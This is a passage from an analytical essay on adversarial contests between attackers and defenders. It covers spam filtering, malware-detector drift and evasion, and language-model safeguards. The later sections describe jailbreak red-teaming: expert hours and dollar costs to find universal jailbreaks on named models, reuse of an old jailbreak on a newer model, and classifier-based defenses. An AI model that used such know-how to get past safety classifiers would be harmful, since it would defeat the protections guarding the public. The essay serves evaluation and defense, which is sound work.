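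Facebook built its defenses around the length of these rounds. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a system that checks activity on the site in real time for phishing, fraud and spam. The broadcaster SBS reported that the system handled 650,000 actions a second at its peak and that a team of 30 supervised it.

Stein and colleagues divide each round into four phases, which Zeltser also describes in *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses*. During the attack phase, nobody has noticed the attack and it runs almost freely. During the detection phase, the defender knows about the attack but hasn't yet developed a response. The defense phase begins when the response takes effect and lasts until the attacker realizes that the attack has stopped working. During the mutation phase, the attacker looks for a variation that gets through, and then the next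 round starts. The attacker has the advantage in the first two phases and the defender in the last two.

An invented example shows why Facebook cared so much about response time. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 messages an hour, the defender takes six hours to block them, and the attacker takes another 18 hours to notice and find a new variation. The defender blocks 75% of the messages, and 60,000 get through each day. If the defender responds in one hour instead, each round lasts 19 hours and about 12,600 messages get through each day. The defender now blocks about 95%, although it is no better at predicting new variations and faces them more often.

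If the attacker and the defender each keep responding at the same speed, the share of attacks blocked also stays the same, however many variations the attacker tries. In that case, the harm levels off even though the tactics continue to escalate or cycle.

The defender can also gain by lengthening the last two phases. Fawcett suggested hiding how a filter works or deceiving spammers about it. Email programs that block remote pictures until the user asks for them already cut off one source of feedback. According to a history of spam filtering on the website 150sec, spammers put invisible pictures in their messages. When a recipient opened a message, the email program fetched the picture from the spammer's computer, and the spammer learned that this version had reached an inbox.

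None of this ended the contest for the defenders. In Facebook's *My first year fighting spam*, an engineer describes joining a team in 2011 that dealt with the most urgent attacks and built more defenses when things were quiet.

Google faced a similar problem with advertisements, where the hostile party is a paying customer. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley et al., 2011) describes its system, which combined automatic decisions with review by human experts because wrongly blocking an honest advertiser and wrongly accepting a fraudulent one are both expensive. Google also assessed the system's performance independently of its verdicts, since a classifier can't count the bad advertisements it mistakes for good ones. The system was built on the assumption that new kinds of fraud would keep appearing. The paper explains how to keep up with them, but gives little basis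 for judging whether the contest cycles or escalates.

### Making spam harder to send

Better classifiers were only part of what kept spam out of inboxes. Ramachandran and Feamster, in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (2006), argued that filters should give more weight to where messages come from. They studied more than 10 million spam messages received at one collection point over 18 months and found that most came from a few regions of the internet's address space. Feamster said in a Georgia Tech press release that content-based filters were losing because rewriting a message is easier than building a filter. Changing how messages travel takes spammers more effort than rewriting them.

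Mail providers therefore keep records of how senders have behaved and filter messages by sender reputation as well as content. The oldest version is a blacklist of addresses known to send spam. But botnets undermine blacklists, because each hijacked computer may send only a few messages within a few minutes, then stop, leaving little history to judge it by.

The sources of spam were also less stable than they had seemed. Virus Bulletin's *An update on spamming botnets* (2009) covered four years of spam and found that a previously unreported part of the address space had become a major source in the last two years, while spamming in general was spreading to more addresses. In Microsoft's *Today is my six year mark* (2010), an engineer who had fought spam since 2004 named botnets as the biggest change of that period, followed by the hijacking of reputations. Reputation had made spam harder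 to send, but spammers learned to exploit the reputations of Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail by sending through them, since other providers could hardly block those services.

Authentication addresses the narrower problem of forged return addresses. By default, email lets a sender write any return address, so a spammer can pose as a bank. Several standards now let the receiving provider check that a message came from the domain it names. Spammers adopted one of the early standards, Sender ID, faster than legitimate senders did, because anyone can register a new domain and authenticate it. Authentication verifies the domain but not the sender's honesty. Its main benefit is that an honest domain can build a reputation that others can't easily use.

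Google and Yahoo made this close to compulsory for large senders in February 2024. Anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts must authenticate them, offer an easy way to unsubscribe from marketing mail, and keep their reported spam rate below 0.3%. These requirements put the burden on senders to show that their mail is wanted, so enforcing them doesn't depend on recognizing any particular trick.

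Other defenders went after the botnets. Kreibich and colleagues (2009) describe how one botnet, Storm, appeared in 2006 and was among the dominant sources of spam by 2007. In November 2008, internet carriers disconnected McColo, a California hosting company whose machines controlled several large botnets. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost at once, a larger one-day drop than any filter improvement has ever produced, but it recovered over the following months as the operators found other hosts.

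### What a spam campaign earns

The models of spam assumed that a sender stops when disguising a message costs more than delivering it is worth. Chris Kanich and colleagues measured the value of delivery in *Spamalytics* (2008). They infiltrated the Storm botnet and changed the links in some of its advertisements to lead to a harmless imitation of an online pharmacy, which recorded attempted purchases but took no money. About 350 million messages produced 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.5 million messages.

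The average purchase was close to $100, so the whole campaign would have brought in about $2,700, or less than $8 per million messages. Spam at that rate makes sense only if sending costs almost nothing, which was roughly the case with a botnet, since the owners of the hijacked computers paid for the electricity and the connection. A measure that added a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each message would have added $100 per million, far more than the campaign brought in.

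These figures help explain why so much spam stayed easy to detect. A million messages brought in only a few dollars, which left little to spend on disguising them more carefully. However, the figures apply to one botnet and mainly to one pharmacy campaign. A fraudster who hopes to get $50,000 from a company's accounts department has reason to spend hours on a single message.

Payment was another weak point for spammers. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods through spam links and found that a handful of banks processed the payments for 95% of the drugs, software and imitation luxury goods advertised in the spam they studied. A spammer can register a new domain in minutes but needs much longer to find another bank that will accept such customers, so pressure on banks and card networks targets the part of the business that is slowest to replace.

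### A steady block rate

Spam's share of email has fallen. Kaspersky, a security company, recorded daily shares between 44% and 91% in 2006. Its annual figures for worldwide email were about 47% in 2024 and 45% in 2025. Spam has neither disappeared nor displaced legitimate email, which is at least consistent with its volume settling at a stable level.

Gmail's published block rate has been steady for years. In 2015, Google said that spam made up less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox, and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in the spam folder. In 2023, it said that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. At a block rate of 99.9%, about 15 million messages a day would still get through.

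Spammers' tactics have kept changing, even when filter performance has held steady. In the 2000s, a US government program called TREC ran public tests of spam filters. Filters performed about equally well on older and newer email, as long as they trained on mail from the same period. But filters trained on spam even a few weeks out of date did much worse than filters trained on recent spam. Performance held steady because the filters kept retraining, so the first result alone doesn't show that the contest had settled. A provider that stopped retraining would have seen its block rate fall within weeks.

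Barracuda, an email security company, and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago studied a large sample of malicious and unwanted email. They estimated that by April 2025 AI wrote 51% of the spam, but only 14% of the attacks that impersonate a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammar mistakes, so bad spelling is no longer much of a warning. Spammers can also use AI to rewrite a message easily and test many versions. It helps them less with sending messages, building a reputation or collecting payment.

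Those estimates come from messages that Barracuda had already detected, and they depend on a program that can be wrong about whether AI wrote a text. The sample would miss any messages that AI helped get past the filter.

The block rates have the same weakness. A provider usually learns that it missed a message when a user reports it, and a user who believes a fraudulent message doesn't report it. Such messages can be counted as legitimate mail, so the rate is most likely to be too high for the most convincing attacks. False positives are easy to undercount too, because few people search their spam folder for mail they weren't expecting. Providers also choose which figures to publish and when. Google published its percentages without the underlying data, and a provider would have little reason to announce that its block rate had dropped for a month.

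A better method is to have people label a random sample of all mail, including messages the filter passed. Hotmail did this in the 2000s, when more than 100,000 volunteers a day each judged one message sent to them. Hotmail used their answers to retrain its filters. The same labels could have shown how much spam the filters were missing, except for frauds that fooled the volunteers too.

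## Malware detectors: decay, retraining and evasion

Mail providers learn about missed spam when users report it, but few users can tell that an app is stealing their data. Labeling malware therefore takes an analyst or a sandbox, an isolated computer where a suspicious program can run without doing damage. This makes labels scarce, and researchers have measured how many a malware detector needs to stay accurate.

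A learned malware detector works much like a spam filter. DREBIN, a well-known research detector for Android, unpacks an app without running it and lists the permissions the app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. Each possible item is a feature in a linear classifier. Other detectors run the app and record its behavior, or map which parts of the program call which others.

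The weights come from labeled examples. Researchers usually take the labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus scanners. They count an app as harmless if no scanner flags it and as malware if at least four do, and they discard the rest. Malware that every scanner misses is therefore labeled harmless in the data.

A detector's weights stay fixed after training, but software keeps changing. New malware families appear, the code of old ones changes, and harmless apps start to use new Android functions. This is called concept drift, and for years the standard way of testing detectors hid it.

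### Scores that borrowed from the future

Published malware detectors had F1 scores as high as 0.99. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most malware and raises few false alarms. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that much of this success came from how researchers divided their data. They had usually mixed apps from several years and picked the test apps at random, so the training data included apps newer than some of the test apps. Programs in a malware family share code, so a detector trained on one member can often recognize the others. But a detector in use also meets families that didn't exist when it was trained.

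Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malware, roughly the share found in practice. When they shuffled the apps across years, the detectors DREBIN and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained the detectors on 2014 and tested them on the next two years, DREBIN's score fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32. Over those two years DREBIN caught 48% of the malware on average, and one in four of its alarms was false. A neural network using the same features as DREBIN scored higher over the same period, at 0.64, although DREBIN beat it for the first few months.

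Two other practices had inflated published scores. MaMaDroid's 0.99 came from a collection that was 86% malware, where false alarms barely lower the score because there are few harmless apps to trigger them. Some studies also took harmless and malicious apps from different years, so a detector can do well by recognizing the year, for example from system functions that Android introduced after the malware appeared.

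The speed of decay varies. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in the extended *TESSERACT*, covered 259,230 Android apps through 2018 and found that drift was weaker for Windows programs and PDF files than for the apps. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, found striking differences between two widely used Android collections from the same period. A later version, *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), warns that a single split into past and future data can give a favorable result by chance, and recommends repeating the test with a window that moves through the data.

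### The labeling bill

The obvious remedy is to retrain the detector every month. Labeling every new app would be expensive, so defenders often use active learning, in which analysts label only the apps the detector classifies with the least confidence. Pendlebury and colleagues compared several labeling budgets over their two test years.

| New labels per month | DREBIN's average F1 | MaMaDroid's average F1 |
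|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| **About 30 (1% of new apps)** | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| **About 150 (5%)** | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| **About 300 (10%)** | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| **About 3,000 (all)** | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labeling 30 apps a month gave DREBIN more than half the benefit of labeling everything, and labeling 150 gave it about 85%. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day, so 150 would take about two days. But their collection had only about 3,000 new apps a month, while VirusTotal processes about 1.8 million files a day. At the same rate, labeling 1% of those files, or 18,000 a day, would take 225 such companies.

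Even when every app was labeled, DREBIN stayed well below the 0.91 it scored on shuffled data, because a detector that retrains monthly always has to classify the newest malware before it has trained on it. Antivirus verdicts also take about a year to become stable, so retraining on last month's verdicts means using some labels that will change.

Better methods reduce the number of labels needed for retraining. The detector in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Yizheng Chen, Zhoujie Ding and David Wagner, 2023) needed 50 labels a month to reach an average F1 of 0.89 on one Android collection, while the best older method needed 400. It was also steadier over six years of data, while the older method had sudden spikes in missed malware. Defenders can save more labels by retraining only when necessary. *Transcend* compares incoming programs with the training data to identify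 an aging detector before its accuracy falls.

The new method's accuracy did not hold steady on a dataset covering more years. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) assembled 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. The table gives scores for detectors that, like DREBIN, examine an app without running it. Both started with apps from 2013.

| | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
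|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard detector, never retrained** | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| **Method of Chen, Ding and Wagner, 400 new labels a month** | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Retraining helped a great deal, but performance still fell a lot with eight times as many labels as had been enough in the earlier study. The exact scores may not carry over to a detector in use, because Kamol and colleagues' collection has a larger share of malware than real app stores and includes only apps they could analyze in three different ways.

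Resetting the detector's alarm threshold may repair part of the decay, and should take fewer labels than learning new malware families. The fixed detector gave a random malicious app a higher score than a random harmless one 98% of the time in 2014 and 84% of the time in the last period. Its F1 fell much further, so it was probably still ranking apps fairly well but using the wrong threshold.

### Changes that someone intended

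These curves don't show how much of the change came from malware authors trying to evade detection. *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) treated such deliberate change as a separate problem. In course slides of the same title about that paper, Baqazi defines adversarial drift as changes designed to evade the classifier now or to make evasion easier later. An attacker can make later evasion easier by slipping misleading examples into the defender's future retraining data.

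Some drift is certainly deliberate. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanners such as VirusTotal and revise the code until no scanner detects it. Lowd and Meek's hypothetical spammer probed a filter in the same way.

But apps also change a lot for reasons other than evasion. Kamol and colleagues measured how much each year's apps differed from those of 2013, and found that harmless apps had changed more than malware. The developers of harmless apps had no reason to disguise them and had probably adopted new Android functions and programming tools. Such changes can still make a detector less accurate, because it may start flagging unfamiliar but harmless code.

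In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes of classifier decay in an Android collection. According to an abstract in King's College London's *CYS Research Seminar* (2023), the rise of two malware families explained most of the drop in performance. This doesn't establish why those families spread, since a family can spread because it evades detection or because it is profitable for the criminals behind it.

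Probably few malware authors were also trying to evade DREBIN or MaMaDroid in particular, because both were research projects. The decay in *TESSERACT* must come mostly from ordinary change and from disguises that were aimed at commercial scanners but also fooled these detectors.

The timing of changes in malware would be better evidence of evasion. If malware changes soon after a detector is updated, in the features the update relies on, while harmless apps keep those features, evasion is the likely cause. Guerra and colleagues could attempt part of this comparison for spam because SpamAssassin's rules and release dates are public. An antivirus company could also secretly run a second detector, built on different features, and never act on its verdicts. Malware authors could then test only against the public detector. If the public detector decayed faster than the secret one, and the gap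 was larger than in earlier trials without attacks, the increase would be a rough measure of evasion.

Ordinary drift can also make deliberate evasion easier. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) trained detectors on Android apps from 2008 to 2020 and tested them on later apps, both unaltered and with features altered to evade detection. Accuracy fell on both the unaltered and altered apps as the time between the training and test data grew. Retraining on all earlier years reduced the loss of robustness but did not remove it. The alterations changed only the numbers describing an app, so some might be impossible to make in a working program.

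Kantchelian and colleagues recommended responding quickly when analysts correct a label and keeping a separate classifier for each malware family, so that tampering with one classifier leaves the others intact. Separate classifiers should also reduce the risk of cycling, because retraining against a new family wouldn't undo the defense against an old one.

### Hardening against one generator

Malware modified to evade a detector must still work. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues analyze what this requirement means for attackers. Although an attacker can in theory change each feature independently, one edit to a real file may change several at once. For example, removing a script from a PDF also makes the file smaller, which might make it look more suspicious to a detector. They call these unintended changes side-effect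 features, and they prove which conditions are necessary and sufficient for an attack on real files to exist.

That restriction gives detectors only limited protection. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) describes an attack generator for malicious PDF files that makes random changes, checks in a sandbox that the file is still harmful, and keeps changing the most promising variants. It needs the detector's score for each variant but no knowledge of how the detector works. On a single desktop computer, it disguised all 500 test files from each of two detectors, taking about a week for one detector and about two days for the other.

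The second detector, Hidost, was supposed to resist evasion. An attack that its designers considered the strongest conceivable of its type had raised the number of malicious files it missed only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. Xu and colleagues traced both detectors' failures to their reliance on superficial features. For instance, malicious PDFs in the training data rarely contained fonts because their creators hadn't bothered to include text. One detector had therefore learned to treat missing fonts as an important sign of malware, although a lack of fonts doesn't make a file harmful.

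Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) then used this generator for adversarial training in *Hardening Classifiers against Evasion*. They found a small error in the original program and measured a success rate of about 84% against the version of Hidost that Xu and colleagues had attacked. In each round, they ran the generator on 40 malicious files, added the successful disguises to the training data and retrained the detector. After ten rounds, which took about six days, the generator could find no new disguises for those files.

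They also ran the generator on 100 files not used in the retraining. The original detector resisted 16% of these attacks, and the retrained one resisted 96%. For a newer version of Hidost, retraining raised the figure from 2% to 99%. Accuracy on ordinary files barely changed. The generator searched for new evasions against each retrained detector, so the contest had settled in the defender's favor, at least against this generator.

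The retrained detectors did much worse against a different generator, MalGAN, resisting 0% of its attacks in most cases. MalGAN uses neural networks and, unlike the first generator, information about which features the detector examines. Attacks that place malicious content inside a harmless file also defeated most of the retrained detectors. Retraining had taught them to recognize patterns typical of one generator. Markasserithodi and colleagues found the same problem with jailbreaks, where a defender trained against PAIR gained almost no protection against PAP.

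Tong and colleagues had more success when they considered what the malware needs in order to work. They removed or replaced parts of malicious PDFs and checked in a sandbox whether the files still worked. In the older version of Hidost, they found eight features out of about 6,000 that an attacker can't easily change without breaking the attack. They then retrained the detector against a simulated attacker who could change any feature except those eight. The new detector resisted 87% of the original generator's attacks, slightly fewer than before, but all of MalGAN's.

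A detector that used only the eight essential features made too many mistakes on ordinary files. Tong and colleagues also attacked another detector by exploiting a flaw in how it read PDFs. The attack defeated the version limited to essential features every time. The version retrained with all its features, while treating the essential ones as fixed, resisted 98% of those attacks, evidently because its training had given it other ways to recognize the malware.

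### Attackers who don't need the mathematics

Much research on evasion uses gradients, which show how each small change to an input would alter the detector's score. Computing them normally requires a copy of the detector or a good imitation. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued that attackers outside research don't compute them. Their conclusion came from a collaboration between industry and academia. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the collaboration could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients.

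*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't inspect these detectors and aren't meant to query them. The most practical attacks are simple changes made without knowledge of the detector.

The lack of known cases is evidence about what attackers usually do, but it is weaker evidence about the most skilled attackers, because a defender who misses an attack can't record how the attacker prepared it.

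Attackers can also adapt without gradients, as Xu and colleagues' generator does. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes, measures their effect and keeps the best, and assumes that the rest of the search would be much the same. Malware developers already do something similar by hand when they revise their programs after reading scanner results. Defenders can therefore use Apruzzese and colleagues' argument to decide which methods to worry about first, but it doesn't make attackers any less adaptive.

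Computing power was already a minor obstacle in 2016, when one desktop computer was enough. The harder part was writing a program that could edit files without breaking them and test thousands of variants. Capable coding agents can now do much of that work cheaply, so what attackers did before 2023 may be a poor guide to what they will do next. Attackers still need feedback from the detector, and submitting many test files may alert the defender. If crude disguises remain profitable, as they did for many spammers, attackers have little reason to build anything better.

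### Steady accuracy while the malware changes

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares a fixed detector with monthly retraining on a 14-month collection of Windows malware. The fixed detector was trained on the first three months, and over the following months, families absent from that training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the malware. It caught 97% to 99% of the malware from known families but only 70% to 96% from new ones. False alarms also increased. At a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless programs, the detector flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another.

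The detector retrained monthly caught 99.5% of malware in the last two months, compared with 96.2% for the fixed one, so retraining removed almost nine-tenths of the misses. False alarms stayed below 0.2% except in one month, when they reached 0.34%. The contest had nearly settled in terms of the share of malware that got through, although the malware kept changing.

It is harder to tell whether those changes escalate or cycle. Pendlebury and colleagues ran part of a cross-time test by training detectors on newer apps and testing them on older ones. DREBIN scored 0.76 on this test and 0.58 when trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, while MaMaDroid scored 0.49 and 0.32. If malware authors had kept returning to a few old methods, the two directions should have given similar scores. The difference suggests escalation, though changes in harmless apps probably account for some of it.

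*McNdroid* offers very weak evidence of cycling. One detector that combined several kinds of features and was trained only on apps from 2013 had an average F1 of 0.40 on apps from 2016 and 2017, but 0.48 on apps from 2018 to 2025. Some old traits may have returned, but scores varied so much from year to year that a different mix of malware families could easily explain the gap.

Overall, defenders who keep retraining their detectors maintain fairly steady accuracy, while many who stop see it fall quickly, especially on Android. The effort needed to stay accurate may also grow, since a constant 400 labels a month gave less protection in the later years of *McNdroid* than in the earlier ones.

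## Safeguards on released language models

Most leading language models run on company servers, behind filters that the company can change at any time. Outsiders therefore often can't repeat last year's test on last year's system, whereas they can still run a malware detector from 2014 on this year's apps. For language models, they instead have a record of how many hours of expert time or how many dollars it took to break each model when it was new.

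### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has evaluated more than 30 AI systems since November 2023. By December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the answers these jailbreaks obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies described comes from two tests by the Institute's red team, which he leads. Both tests used requests for help with biological weapons, on systems released six months apart. The testers found and applied a publicly known attack on the first system but had to invent one for the second, so some of the 40-fold difference is the extra time it takes to invent an attack.

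Some of the gap between the two systems may also reflect a difference between companies. The Institute doesn't name the systems, and Davies reported that among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. If the two systems came from different companies, a tenfold gap could have existed without any progress over time.

The type of request matters even more. Breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers often build a filter for one category and rely on refusal training for the rest. Categories with few innocent uses are also easier to block without annoying ordinary users. Protected categories can still have gaps, and the UK AI Security Institute found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

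Later figures come mostly from hacking requests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article from May 2026, reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* identifies the model as GPT-5.5 and adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, as cited by the security vendor Penligent, the Institute found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

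| System | Type of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier of two leading systems, 2024–2025** | Biological | 10 minutes |
| **Later of the two** | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| **One model, 2025** | Biological | About 5 hours |
| **The same model** | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| **GPT-5.5, spring 2026** | Hacking | About 6 hours |
| **GPT-5.6, before its July 2026 release** | Hacking | Hours, in some rounds |

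The six-hour and seven-hour figures were for different requests, so the gap between them isn't evidence of a slight decline. The six hours might be better compared with the ten minutes for categories other than biology. If hacking was one of those categories, protection had improved greatly by 2026, but Davies didn't say which categories he meant.

These are also the times needed to discover a jailbreak. Once a method leaks, other people can use it in minutes instead of spending seven hours finding one, unless the developer has already blocked it.

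More capable models can still be jailbroken. In a public attack competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. The Institute attributes gains in resistance mostly to how much effort a developer put into its defenses. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its filter hasn't improved as well.

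### What a jailbreak costs to find

FAR.AI measured the same thing in money. In July 2026 it published a leaderboard of four companies' leading models, all tested with the same attacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand, choosing blocks that tend to work.

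Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers screened the attacks in three stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least half of eight harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Then it had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests. The researchers ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in that area and counted any that succeeded on at least 75% of them as a universal jailbreak.

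| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI)** | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google)** | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| **Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic)** | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI)** | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The $58 and $278 figures come from Timm and colleagues. The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which also gives $24 for hacking requests on Grok. All these costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would actually pay. The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large for such details to matter.

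An attacker who can choose among models will try those with weak safeguards. The safeguards on Claude or GPT therefore prevent misuse only to the extent that less protected models are less useful, as they sometimes are. In July 2026 the UK and US institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and NIST reports that its safeguards allow help with developing software exploits. But in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5.

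### What it means that two models held

The zeros in the table are real successes, but they don't prove that a model has no weak points. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the share of such attacks that would work is probably below 0.3%. In a space of 100 million combinations, 0.3% would be 300,000 attacks, so a model that passes the test could still have many thinly spread weak points.

The more serious limitation is that the attacks were fixed in advance, so the leaderboard provides almost no evidence about attackers that learn. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack in response to the target's replies because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They note that such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

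The Institute's experts broke GPT-5.5 in about six hours in the spring. When FAR.AI tested it at the end of June, it found no universal jailbreak among the 1,500 attacks. OpenAI had updated the model's safeguards in between, which may account for some of the difference. GPT-5.6 also had universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, but none on the leaderboard two weeks into July. According to Penligent, OpenAI had blocked the specific attacks it knew about, and the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

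The judge makes it even harder for an attack to pass the test. Compared with human reviewers, it wrongly reported success in only 2.3% of failed attacks but missed about 24% of real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely above the threshold. In biology, where the judge missed about a third of successes, even a perfect attack would usually fall short. The misses probably aren't spread that evenly, since ten expert attacks cleared the threshold in biology on an earlier Grok model. But a zero for biology is weaker evidence of safety than a zero for hacking, where the judge missed only 11% of successes.

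FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Failing it reveals a well-known weakness that is easy to exploit, but passing it means only that the test found no such weakness.

### Old jailbreaks on new models

An old attack can work on a new model. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. They took a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 that somebody had shared on social media and tried it unchanged on the successor, V4-Pro. It worked on 100% of their harmful requests, all of which V4-Pro had refused when asked directly. Reusing the jailbreak took about 15 minutes.

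To show a cycle, a tester needs to see an attack work, fail against a retrained model, and then work again. The jailbreak worked on DeepSeek V3.2 and on the next model, but nobody has reported a version in between that resisted it. Struppek and colleagues reasonably conclude that DeepSeek's updates, if there were any, never dealt with the problem, so this case isn't a cycle.

The bug-bounty company 0DIN reports in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* that eleven jailbreaks from its catalog worked on the Claude model Fable 5 within hours of its release. By the same test, these would be evidence of cycling only if an earlier Claude model had learned to resist them. Otherwise, they are attacks that no Claude model had yet defeated, or attacks on other companies' models that also worked on Fable 5. 0DIN sells security products, so it has an interest in reporting a high count.

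The evidence on Grok is slightly better, because FAR.AI ran the same attacks on two versions. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal jailbreaks in biology that expert attacks had found in Grok 4.3, but in each of the other four areas it had about as many as before or more. This possible slippage might be the start of a cycle, or Grok 4.5 might be better at following complicated prompts, including hostile ones. We can't tell which from only two versions.

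For models with published weights, retraining can't remove an old jailbreak from the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone can keep the vulnerable version. The UK AI Security Institute adds that users can cheaply strip out the refusal training and switch off any accompanying filter. Attackers can keep trying new methods on a downloaded copy, but the defender can't update it in response.

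### Classifiers around the model

The models that held up against attacks on the leaderboard all have defenses beyond refusal training. Anthropic added constitutional classifiers to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced its own layered system two months later. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of both companies' current safeguards to more than a year of work on such layers.

A classifier of this kind is a smaller AI system that reads the conversation and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Its "constitution" is a written list of what is and isn't allowed. A language model uses the list to generate large numbers of allowed and forbidden requests and replies, then rewrites many of them in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifier trains on these examples. When the rules change, the company can generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the main model,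 which is much faster than another round of refusal training. An attacker now has to find one input that gets the model to answer and also gets past the classifier.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on a prototype, nobody found a universal jailbreak that extracted as much detail as an unguarded model would give. A later version, built to refuse less, had a refusal rate on real traffic 0.38 percentage points higher than an unguarded model's and took 23.7% more computing power to run. Anthropic put a demonstration online in February 2025, and within a week four participants had beaten all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

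Refusal rates and computing requirements have since fallen. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) screens every exchange with a classifier that needs little computing power, and runs a more demanding one only on suspicious exchanges. The first classifier reads the model's internal activity, which the model has to compute anyway. This system refused about 0.05% of real traffic and needed a fortieth of the computing power of a version that ran the second classifier on every exchange.

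Successful attacks have sometimes led developers to redesign their safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a universal jailbreak, found by government testers, that led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. Automated search has also beaten strong classifiers. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced a technique that uses it to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

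### Who pays for the false alarms

A refusal rate of 0.05% across all traffic can hide a much higher rate for a few users. Biologists ask a small share of the questions, so a classifier could block nearly all of their questions and barely change the overall rate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a similar case. The company launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology queries blocked, because it considered the model capable of giving significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. A weaker Claude model answered the blocked queries.

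In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out more harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology-related blocks fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results or symptoms now usually get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't, so professional researchers remain largely shut out.

Anthropic treats the extra blocking as a safety margin. If the classifier blocks many requests that are probably harmless, an attack that slightly misleads it will get only those requests through, not the dangerous ones. The August change reduced this margin. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no figure for how much harder or easier the classifier became to jailbreak. In the invented spam example, relaxing the filter brought the spam back.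 A better classifier can avoid this by relaxing only where the users are harmless. Nobody outside the company can yet say whether the August change achieved that or made attacks easier.

### Repairing a hole within weeks

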